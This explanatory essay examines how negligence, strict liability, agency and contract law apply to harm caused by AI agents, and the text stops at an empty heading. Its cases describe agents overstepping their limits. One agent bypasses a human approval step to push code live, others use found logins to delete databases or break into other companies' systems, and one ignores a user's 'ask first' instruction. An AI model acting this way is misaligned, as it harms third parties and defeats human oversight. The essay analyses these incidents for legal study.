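# Liability for AI Agents: Extending Existing Law or Writing New Rules

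## What is the choice between old liability law and new rules for AI agents?

Courts use liability law to decide who must pay when one person or company harms another. Judges and legislators made most of its rules before computers existed, with people, animals, factories and manufactured goods in mind. AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks with little human supervision, now make purchases, install code and work inside other companies' websites. When an agent causes a loss, courts can apply the existing rules, or legislatures can write new ones for AI.

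Lawyers and governments disagree about how far existing liability rules can be extended to AI agents. The question is no longer hypothetical, since Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken containment and hacked other companies, including the model-hosting firm Hugging Face. The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

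### AI agents and the companies behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, to reach a goal someone has set. A large language model usually works out the next step. Ordinary software around the model, often called scaffolding, turns its output into a web search, a database query or a payment and passes the result back. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such systems with older assistants like Siri and Alexa. Nobody programs an agent's route to the goal in advance, and the same instruction can lead to different actions.

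A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if a human acts on it, whereas an agent acts by itself. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a real example. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's code, but the head of engineering, who was supposed to approve the fix before it went live, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and put the fix into production.

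Several companies are usually involved in making and using an agent. The developer trains the underlying model, a system provider builds the agent on that model, and a deployer uses the agent for its own purposes. Other firms may supply the tools, the building platform or the cloud servers, and an individual user may type the instructions. One company can have more than one of these roles. A third party is someone harmed by the agent who has no contract with those who made or used it.

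The developer shapes the model's basic behaviour but, as IMDA observes, sees little of how customers will use it. The deployer knows that use in detail but can do little to change the model. This division of control and knowledge causes much of the difficulty in assigning blame.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a car-hire firm uses an AI agent to settle its suppliers' invoices. A software company built the agent on a developer's model. When the agent is blocked partway through an invoice, it uses a login it finds in an old file to enter the supplier's computer system and deletes records there. The supplier loses $2 million. Nobody told the agent to do this. The developer's tests had shown similar conduct in 1 in 1,000 runs.

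| Role | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model and ran the tests |
| System provider | The software company that built the invoice agent |
| Deployer | The car-hire firm |
| Third party | The supplier |

The supplier has a contract with the car-hire firm for the goods it sells, but no term in that contract deals with access to computers, so for this harm the supplier is in a third party's position. It has no contract with the software company or the developer. A failure rate of one run in 1,000 matters because agents run often. If ordinary use resembled the tests, a firm that ran the agent 1,000 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

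The invented case is plausible. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, and caused an outage of more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). The founder's account, reported in eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, is that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live data and the backups. Critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," the founder replied in a post quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The hosting company later recovered the more recent data. The legal position was simpler than in the invented case because the agent damaged the business that was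 using it, and that business could seek a remedy under its own contracts, whereas the invented supplier never chose to use an agent.

In a hypothetical from IMDA's paper, a woman asks her personal assistant agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent cannot reach a document it needs, so it hacks the cloud company that stores the document, exposing other customers' data. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a similar story that later came out of Australia. A user told an agent to find a way into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place.

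### The main kinds of liability

The supplier's most obvious route to compensation is tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. The usual tort claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must show that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, that the defendant fell below the standard a reasonable person in its position would have met, that this failure caused the loss, and that a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of loss. In the United States, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

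Strict liability is liability for harm even where the defendant took reasonable care. Its classic English source is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water burst from a landowner's reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner had to pay without proof of carelessness, because someone who brings a dangerous thing onto land is liable for the damage if it escapes. Some members of the working group behind IMDA's paper saw a useful analogy with an agent that behaves unexpectedly, but others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

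Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. Much of it is strict, meaning the injured person has to prove a defect but not that anyone was careless. Ramakrishnan notes that no American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, which determines whether these rules apply to it.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else. If a delivery driver runs over a cyclist on the job, the employer pays, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. Agency law is a related body of rules under which a principal authorises a legal agent to deal with outsiders on the principal's behalf. Vicarious liability starts from a wrong by a person, and an AI agent is not a person in law, so the shared word "agent" is not enough to make a company answer for its AI agent as it would for an employee.

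Contract differs from all of these because it rests on what the parties agreed. The developer, the software company and the car-hire firm can settle among themselves who bears which losses, and the stronger party will often push the risk onto the weaker one. Under the doctrine of privity, however, only the parties to a contract can ordinarily enforce it or have duties under it. If the software company had promised the car-hire firm that the agent would never enter another company's systems, the supplier could not sue on that promise. Likewise, a clause in which the developer disclaims all responsibility to the software company does not bind the supplier.

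To prove fraud, a claimant must show scienter, a guilty state of mind that can be either intent or recklessness. A seller who gives a false figure has scienter if they know it is false, but not if they honestly believe it. When software produced the false figure, the claimant must show that a person or company had scienter, and it may be that none did.

### What liability rules are supposed to achieve

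IMDA's working group, more than twenty people from Singapore's legal community, broadly agreed on four aims for judging liability rules. Accountability means those who were at fault, or who took on an obligation, should answer for the harm. Compensation means restoring victims, as far as money can, to where they were before the harm. Deterrence means the prospect of paying should make companies more careful. The group treated the fourth aim, innovation, as a balancing factor, since burdensome rules may keep useful products off the market.

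No rule serves all four equally well. Suppose a court found that the developer, the software company and the car-hire firm had all taken reasonable care. The supplier would then bear the whole $2 million under negligence, while under strict liability it would recover the money from a company that had not been careless. Some of the group objected that strict liability would treat firms that invest in testing the same as firms that do not. This seems overstated, because although both would pay for the harm their agents cause, the careful firm's agents should cause less of it if testing works.

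The worry about innovation has more merit. A general-purpose model benefits many people who pay its developer nothing. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its model does, but receives only part of the benefit, may hold back models worth releasing. Ramakrishnan uses this argument to defend negligence against stricter rules.

Deterrence is the aim of liability that connects it to alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. The invoice agent pursued the goal it had been given but exceeded those limits. A developer can often reduce such behaviour with more training and testing, which take money and time. Who pays for the supplier's loss affects whether the developer thinks the extra work is worthwhile.

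### From old rules to new regimes

The options range from applying existing liability law to AI agents unchanged to writing entirely new rules, and a legal system can fall at different points in that range for different kinds of harm.

At one end, courts apply an old rule unchanged, as American judges have mostly done so far. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports on a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions in which AI played a role in the parties' arguments. The study found that courts relied mainly on existing doctrines. This is decent evidence of judges' habits but weaker evidence about agents, since AI can figure in an argument without having acted on its own.

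Courts can go a step further and adapt an existing rule. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that judges adjusted tort law to the risks of the internet without replacing it, and can do the same for AI. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), judges had to adapt contract law to trades made by software. After a technical failure at a cryptocurrency exchange, two programs traded at about 250 times the market rate. Contract law lets a party escape a deal made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake, but no person had been involved in making these deals. The majority looked at what the programmer had known when writing the code, found no knowledge of the mistake, and held the trades binding. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the prices could have failed to see that they were an error. The majority's approach suits a program that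 follows fixed rules but is harder to apply to an agent that may do things no programmer contemplated.

A legislature can also change one rule and leave the rest in place. A California statute, for example, bars defendants from arguing, as a defence to civil liability, that the AI acted autonomously. The claimant must still prove an ordinary case. The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers defective AI systems that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026.

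The most far-reaching option is a statute that creates a separate liability regime, as Britain has done for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for the way the vehicle drives itself, and responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer. A 2018 Act protects users from civil claims. Soder and colleagues take this as a model for AI agents. They propose five levels of autonomy, with the user mainly liable at the lowest level and liability shifting towards developers and providers as the user loses control.

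People disagree about how far along the range the law needs to move. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says that existing frameworks "do not account for autonomous AI agents." Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, attributes such views to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and argues that tort law needs only targeted refinements. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American judges often follow, is taking a similar approach in its project on civil liability for artificial intelligence, which is to draw principles from existing tort doctrines.

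Official groups in two countries also lean towards existing law. Most of IMDA's working group, which included employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google, thought contract and negligence law could handle many cases, though claimants would struggle to prove what went wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored panel of legal experts, concluded in 2026 that there was "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not cover AI failures. It added, the Law Gazette reports, that courts do not appear to have applied negligence this way yet, so its conclusion rests more on principle than on decided cases.

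Both groups encountered the same problem, that an agent can do harm even when everyone behaves reasonably. In England, strict product liability does not cover such cases because the Consumer Protection Act does not extend to pure software. Whether the hypothetical supplier's case is one of them depends largely on whether a developer can see a model fail in 1 of 1,000 test runs, release it, and still have taken reasonable care.

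## When is someone negligent if an AI agent causes harm?

To win in negligence, the supplier in the invented case would have to prove that each company it sued owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused its loss. It would also have to prove that the loss was not too remote and was of a kind for which courts award damages. Solicitors Journal found no court case that directly applied these elements to AI agents, so most of the analysis rests on older cases and hypotheticals.

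In the most detailed hypothetical, a personal assistant agent hacks a cloud company to book a class. IMDA's working group added details that make blame hard to assign. The user, Alice, had told the agent to ask her before any high-impact action. Company Y, which built the agent, had warned users that it might act unexpectedly. The cloud company, Z, had industry-standard security and was down for maintenance when the agent needed a document. In its written reasoning, the agent classed the hack as high-impact but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. Z lost money through extra downtime, and some of the people whose documents leaked became victims of identity theft.

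### Duty of care

The group generally agreed that harm to Z and to the other victims was foreseeable. It was less sure about proximity, which a claimant in Singapore must also show. Proximity is the closeness and directness of the relationship between claimant and defendant. Y had no dealings with the people whose documents leaked, and a duty to them would come close to a duty to the whole world. But companies intend their agents to be used on a large scale, and customers often expect the companies to patch security holes after release. Some members also thought that the more control a company has over an agent, the more it ought to have potential victims in mind.

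Proximity would affect the three companies in the invented case differently. The car-hire firm trades with the supplier and knows whose invoices the agent is handling. The software company knows only that its customers have suppliers. The developer may not know that anyone is using its model for invoices.

### The rule against purely financial loss

A defendant that owes people a duty not to injure them or damage their property usually has no duty to protect them from purely financial loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the lost profit on batches it could not melt while the power was off, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property. Judges worry that without this limit, one careless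 act could create liabilities to an unlimited number of people.

A claimant in England can generally recover purely financial loss only if there was a "special relationship" in which the defendant assumed responsibility, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains. American courts apply a similar rule, with exceptions that vary by state.

This rule matters more for software agents than for cars, because the harm agents cause is mostly financial. Z's downtime and the losses from identity theft may both fall under it. Deleted records are harder to classify. If a court treats them as damaged property, the supplier can claim the cost of restoring them and the losses that followed. Otherwise, the supplier may be unable to recover any of the $2 million, however careless the defendants were.

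Ramakrishnan wants American courts to relax the rule when a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Using someone else's login to enter a computer system and delete records should qualify. An advantage of the proposal is that ordinary mistakes, such as a badly worded email that loses a sale, would stay under the existing rule. But judges would have to extend present law, and a supplier suing today could not count on them to do so.

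### What reasonable care requires

IMDA's group approached the question of breach by asking what each company controls and what it could therefore have done. Its answers for the three main roles, drawn from the hypothetical and from its wider discussion, were roughly these:

| Role | What it controls | Precautions a court might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safety testing, limits built into the model | Train the model to follow instructions; add guardrails against illegal or harmful acts; tell customers about risky behaviour that remains |
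| System provider | The agent's tools, standing instructions and access controls | Test the agent for unsafe acts; add safeguards if the results are poor; give users a way to approve actions |
| Deployer | The task, the agent's permissions, human oversight | Choose suitable tasks; limit what the agent can read, change or delete; keep monitoring it |

The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". It doubted that such a user should have to watch an agent constantly when the agent is meant to save her effort. The firm that supplied the browser tool had an easier defence, because the tool had done exactly what the agent selected. It might still be at fault if, for example, the hack had gone through a known harmful website that the firm could have blocked.

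Members disagreed about how much to ask of developers. Some would have made developers responsible only for general risks, such as invented facts, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts, since no developer can anticipate every use of its model. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model and should take strong precautions at the start. The disagreement matters less for the invoice agent, because an agent could get around a block with a login that nobody provided in almost any office task. That looks like a general risk, which even the narrower view would leave with the developer.

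In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications to be liable more often. The Taskforce considers developers of general-purpose models less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

Courts usually start from what similar businesses do, which is difficult with AI because, as Axios notes, norms of reasonable safety are still emerging. But common practice has never been conclusive. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because radios were cheap and reliable and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

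The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later gave his name to a test for breach. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes the test as making a defendant liable only when prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. A court can apply it without a settled industry practice, but needs evidence of the precaution's cost and how much harm the precaution would have prevented.

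Researchers can supply some of that evidence. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Position*, propose using technical research on AI systems to identify which harms are foreseeable and which precautions are reasonable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, goes further and suggests a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. A court applying it would consider whether the developer had built the agent to check its constraints, disclose what it does not know, confirm its course of action with the user and keep a log that investigators can use. These features are sensible, but a court would still have to decide how reliably each must work.

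### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2025, a claim failed in a Georgia court for lack of such evidence. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT wrongly stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which in the United States requires proof of fault. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a plaintiff must prove at least negligence, which courts judge by what a reasonable publisher would do in the defendant's position.

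Walters offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher would have used. He argued instead that OpenAI had been negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the system made things up. The court replied that this would be "strict liability, not negligence", because no amount of care could then protect a developer from liability for its model's mistakes (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog). OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this.

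The decision is a modest precedent because it came from a trial court, in a defamation case about a chatbot, and the claim would have failed for other reasons. The journalist had not believed the output, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. ABA Journal reports that the judge would have ruled for OpenAI even if it had been negligent, because Walters was a public figure and had to prove actual malice, a more serious fault.

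Still, knowing that a model sometimes fails is not enough to make its release careless, and the same would be true of an agent. OpenAI's warnings also counted in its favour, but they would count for less against the supplier, who never saw a warning and could not check the agent's work before it deleted anything.

Another worry, raised on Goldman's blog, is that a company as dominant as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard and will therefore always meet it. *The T.J. Hooper* partly answers this because it allows a claimant to argue that the whole industry is careless, but the claimant must pay for experts who can show what the industry should have done.

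### Foreseeing the harm and foreseeing the act

Courts consider foreseeability at more than one stage of a negligence claim, and they ask a different question at each. For a duty to exist, some harm to the claimant must be foreseeable. At the remoteness stage, the claimant must show that the type of harm was foreseeable, but not the way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children.

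IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen the theft, but it would have foreseen that a trading agent could cause financial loss, if only through bad trades. On this view, the loss is not too remote. Some of the group concluded that unexpected behaviour by agents is less of an obstacle to liability than people assume.

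Much then depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Almost any agent in a business can foreseeably cause "financial loss", while "loss from a break-in to a computer system" is a less obvious result of asking an assistant to book a class. Some members of IMDA's group thought it arguable that the hack in Alice's case was an abnormal escalation from everyday errands, which would make Z's loss too remote. Others answered that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts the risk. Taken literally, that would make every consequence foreseeable, and the requirement would no longer limit liability. The group recognised this difficulty and thought foreseeability would remain a problem unless the claimant could point to a defined type of harm.

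The UK taskforce also considers whether the AI's act was foreseeable, as part of causation. An independent decision by someone else can break the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. For example, a knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing because the attacker chose to commit it. The taskforce sees an AI system's autonomous acts differently, since there may be no other person to hold responsible. It thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for them "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

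This exception matters in the trading agent case. The victims of the theft meet the foreseeability requirement if the court asks only whether financial loss was foreseeable. But if the court also asks whether theft by a trading agent was foreseeable, the company may escape liability, at least if nobody had reported anything similar before. The exception should apply less often as more incidents are reported. After the reports in 2026 of agents using logins they had found and breaking into other companies' systems, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that unauthorised access was unforeseeable. Avoiding tests for such behaviour wouldn't help the developer, because the court asks what a reasonable developer ought to have anticipated.

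Foreseeability also does little to show how blame should be divided. Yao accepts Lior's argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, but replies that this shows only that someone owed a duty. In one case Yao discusses, first reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Anyone could foresee that an agent free to negotiate might overspend, but it is less clear whether the fault lay in the man's loose instruction or in a design that let the agent commit him without asking. Yao wants courts to use the log of the interaction to find the point where the agent departed from its task.

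### Proving what went wrong

The claimant must also show that the loss would not have happened but for the breach. This can be simple to show against a deployer, such as a firm that left a password where the agent could read it, if the agent then used it. It can be harder against a developer, because the claimant has to show that a better-trained model would not have done the same thing. Herbosch points out that even a high-performing system makes errors, so it may be impossible to say whether careless development caused a particular error.

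Members of IMDA's group differed over how serious this is. Some thought courts could handle it as they do other complicated evidence. Others thought AI was a unique case, because a claimant would need access to proprietary code and training data and might still find no agreed measure of how much data is enough. The agent's own reasoning can help. In Alice's case, it suggested that a more careful instruction from her would have made no difference, since the agent had disregarded the one she gave. But such reasoning does not always accurately record why a model acted. The UK statement also predicts "liability gaps" over causation, according to the Law Gazette.

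When it is uncertain whether a doctor's carelessness changed the outcome, some American courts award damages for the lost chance of avoiding harm. Herbosch suggests doing the same for AI. If better training would have had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the supplier's $2 million loss, the supplier would receive $800,000. Someone would still have to estimate that chance, perhaps from the developer's own tests.

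A court can also infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the warehouse staff had done wrong, but barrels do not usually fall out of windows if people are careful, and the court left it to the owner to explain. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the data inside the system.

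The red light is an easy case because the rule against running it is clear and one company usually answers for the car's driving system. An office agent may involve several companies, any of which could have been careless, and its developer can argue that some failures happen however careful everyone is. A record of one failure in 1,000 test runs supports that argument, provided the developer can show that nobody has done much better.

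Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule, similar to one in product liability law. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could put the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. The jury could still find that the developer had been careful, so the rule would ease the claimant's burden of proof but still require fault.

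### The same case under strict liability

Strict liability would remove most of these arguments, but Ryan Calo thinks American judges are unlikely to introduce it unprompted. If he is right, claimants will have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

IMDA's group also applied a strict liability regime to Alice's case. Z and the other victims could claim against any of a defined set of companies, such as the developer, the system provider and the deployer. Those companies would then divide the compensation among themselves according to their responsibility. To spare victims a long wait, one company might have to pay first and recover contributions from the others later. The companies would still have to settle the technical dispute among themselves, but they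 know the technology and can afford experts more easily than the victims can.

Some members thought strict liability would compensate victims sooner and encourage companies to limit what their agents can do. Opponents feared that open-ended liability would keep firms out of the market, because an agent can cause more widespread harm than a factory or a defective appliance. They also thought that users who bore no liability would take less care. The group discussed compromises, including a cap on damages, a limit on how far down the chain of victims liability should reach, and strict liability only for high-risk uses or for sales to consumers. It also considered keeping negligence but shifting the burden of proof, and did not settle on any of these options.

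The group accepted that, given the limits of present guardrails, everyone in Alice's case might have been careful. Under negligence law, Z and the other victims would then bear their own losses. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. That alone does not seem a sufficient objection, since careful driving does not eliminate accidents either. The objection is stronger if agents often do serious harm that no affordable precaution would have prevented.

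### Who pays for the deleted records?

The supplier's best claim is against the car-hire firm. The firm let an AI agent search files that apparently included an old login to another company's system. Removing the login or restricting the agent to current invoices would have taken little effort, and either step would have kept the login from the agent. Misusing a login also causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The supplier can answer the financial-loss rule by arguing that a business with a login to a trading partner's system has assumed responsibility for keeping that login safe. A court would probably find the firm negligent, but it might reduce the damages if the supplier had carelessly left an unused login active. In English law, such fault by the claimant cannot defeat the claim entirely.

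Whether the software company was negligent depends on what it knew or should have known. If the agent failed once in 1,000 runs and each failure caused $2 million in damage, the expected loss would be $2,000 per run. Even if only one failure in 100 did that much damage, the expected loss would still be $20 per run. Making the agent ask before using an unfamiliar login would probably cost far less, because it would seldom need to ask. A company that had seen the developer's test results, or should have found the problem in its own testing, would have little excuse for omitting this safeguard.

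The developer can release a model that it has seen fail once in 1,000 runs and still have taken reasonable care. The test results make the failure foreseeable, but on the reasoning in *Walters* the supplier must also identify something that a reasonable developer would have done differently. The clearest example would be disclosing the results to customers rather than concealing them, and another would be making a known and affordable fix. A developer that had applied the available fixes and disclosed the remaining failure rate should win on breach. One that had not could still argue that it owed no duty to a distant company over a financial loss.

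If the car-hire firm had also removed its old logins, and the agent had got in another way that none of the three companies could reasonably have blocked, the supplier would have to bear the $2 million itself.

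## Is an AI agent an "agent" in the legal sense?

If an employee of the car-hire firm had used the old login and deleted the supplier's records, the firm would probably have to pay the $2 million, however carefully it had chosen and supervised that employee. The supplier would like the same rule to cover the invoice agent, so that it would not have to prove anyone at the firm was careless. American law does not currently extend the rule to software, which cannot be a legal agent or an employee. Courts treat an AI agent as a tool of whoever uses it. This usually leads to the same result as agency law would for contracts and public statements, but often not for accidental harm to outsiders.

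### How legal agency works

Legal agency requires consent from both sides. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the American rules, the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. Paying someone does not by itself create this relationship. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott describes a sponsor that paid $8,000 to the operator of a website. The operator posted an email alleging that a woman owned looted paintings, and she sued them both. The sponsor was not liable for the post because it had no right to control what the operator published.

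A legal agent can make contracts that bind the principal, but needs authority to do so. Actual authority covers whatever the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when others would have charged $100 or $75. The boss never mentioned couriers or prices, but the assistant probably had implied authority to choose that courier, because the job was urgent and the choice was reasonable.

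Apparent authority protects outsiders, who cannot see the principal's private instructions. If the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the legal agent has permission, the principal must honour the deal even if the agent had none. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company told its representative to promise singers payment only out of the revenue from their recitals. The representative promised ordinary fees, and the company was liable for them because no singer would have guessed such an unusual limit. DeMott contrasts this with a 2006 case in which a man bought scrap railway cars with a bad cheque for about $116,000. The seller sued the company whose email domain the man had used, and lost because an email address does not show that its holder may buy railway cars on the company's behalf.

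A legal agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and obedience in return. Loyalty means putting the principal's interests ahead of one's own, and obedience means staying within one's authority and following lawful instructions. A person who breaks these duties may lose pay, owe damages or become personally liable on an unauthorised deal, but these penalties do not deter software.

Vicarious liability has a different test because it concerns torts, not contracts. Under the rule reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for "torts committed by employees while acting within the scope of their employment". That scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not what judges call a "frolic", in which employees pursue a course of their own that they do not mean to serve the employer at all.

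An employee who disobeys orders acts without authority but can still be within the scope of the job. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus, although the company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses. The company was liable because the driver was doing its business at the time, though badly. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who put the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues online, because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta.

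A business that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's torts. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that courts distinguish contractors from employees by looking at the contract and how much control the business had.

### Software as an instrument

Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent. DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter (its main drafter), explains that both parties to an agency relationship must be persons, meaning they can hold legal rights and owe obligations. This includes companies but not programs, which the law treats as instruments of the people using them, like typewriters or fax machines.

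Under the same comment, if a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same legal position as if any other instrument had malfunctioned. DeMott adds that a malfunction is not like an employee's frolic. A deployer therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI agent was acting for its own purposes.

Desai and Riedl also argue that AI agents are not legal agents, partly because software cannot consent to work for anyone. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to keep an agent within its authority.

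The typewriter comparison is dated, because DeMott was writing about programs that make transactions within limits set in their code, whereas the invoice agent worked out for itself how to get past an obstacle. But the comment depends on legal personhood, not on how simple the program is, so more capable AI does not by itself undermine it. The comment also leaves room for change by describing programs as instruments "at present".

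The security expert Bruce Schneier takes the opposite view in *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), arguing that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. A company that hired human writers would be liable for their errors, so if it could avoid that liability by using AI instead, it would have a strong incentive to switch. This is a good concern, but in disputes over information a company's software gave people, judges have addressed it without calling the software a legal agent.

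### Statements made by software

In November 2022, shortly after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page on the same site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

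In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the claim, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", a phrase that later accounts often attribute to the airline. He called it a remarkable submission, since the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, for a total of 812.02 with interest and fees.

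The decision does not bind other courts, and it is narrower than its reputation suggests. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation and won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Treating the chatbot as part of the website made its statement Air Canada's, but Moffatt also had to show negligence. Rivers did not hold that a company must pay for everything its chatbot gets wrong.

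A Munich court took a similar view of authorship in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier reports that the court rejected the defences that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A search engine can more easily present itself as an intermediary when it lists other people's pages than when its software writes new text. The ruling could be expensive for Google if it stands, because tests earlier in 2026 found mistakes in about 10 per cent of the summaries.

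### Contracts made by software

American legislatures recognized contracts made by software before AI agents existed. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. A person can also make a contract with the other party's software. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. DeMott notes that the official commentary describes it as a machine and a tool of the person using it.

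Under Section 14, a contract can be formed without human involvement. If American law governed the sponsorship at Davos, the man whose AI agent agreed to it overnight could not get out of it merely because he was asleep. He might do better if the AI agent were a separate legal agent rather than his instrument, since he could then argue that it had exceeded its authority and that the organisers had no good reason to think otherwise.

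Lawyers still find the concept of authority useful. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider whether the person or company behind an AI agent authorised what it did. Settings and permission toggles could be evidence of express authority, and regularly letting the agent do similar tasks could be evidence of implied authority. A user who knowingly kept the benefit of an unauthorised purchase might also have ratified it (approved it after the fact).

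The user of an instrument can also argue that the contract was a mistake, as the cryptocurrency exchange did in *Quoine v B2C2*. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to ask for an extreme fallback price, 10 bitcoin per unit of ether (another cryptocurrency), whenever it lacked enough market data. The exchange reversed the trades made at that price the next day.

The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge because it considered the programs deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so they did only what a programmer had written them to do. B2C2's programmer did not believe, when setting the price, that someone would accept it only by mistake, so the exchange was liable for reversing the trades.

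The user's instructions and spending limits for an AI agent are the nearest equivalents to the programmer's choice of price. A court following the majority could look at what the user knew when setting them, but this would reveal little if the user only told the agent to get a good deal.

### When the vendor is the legal agent

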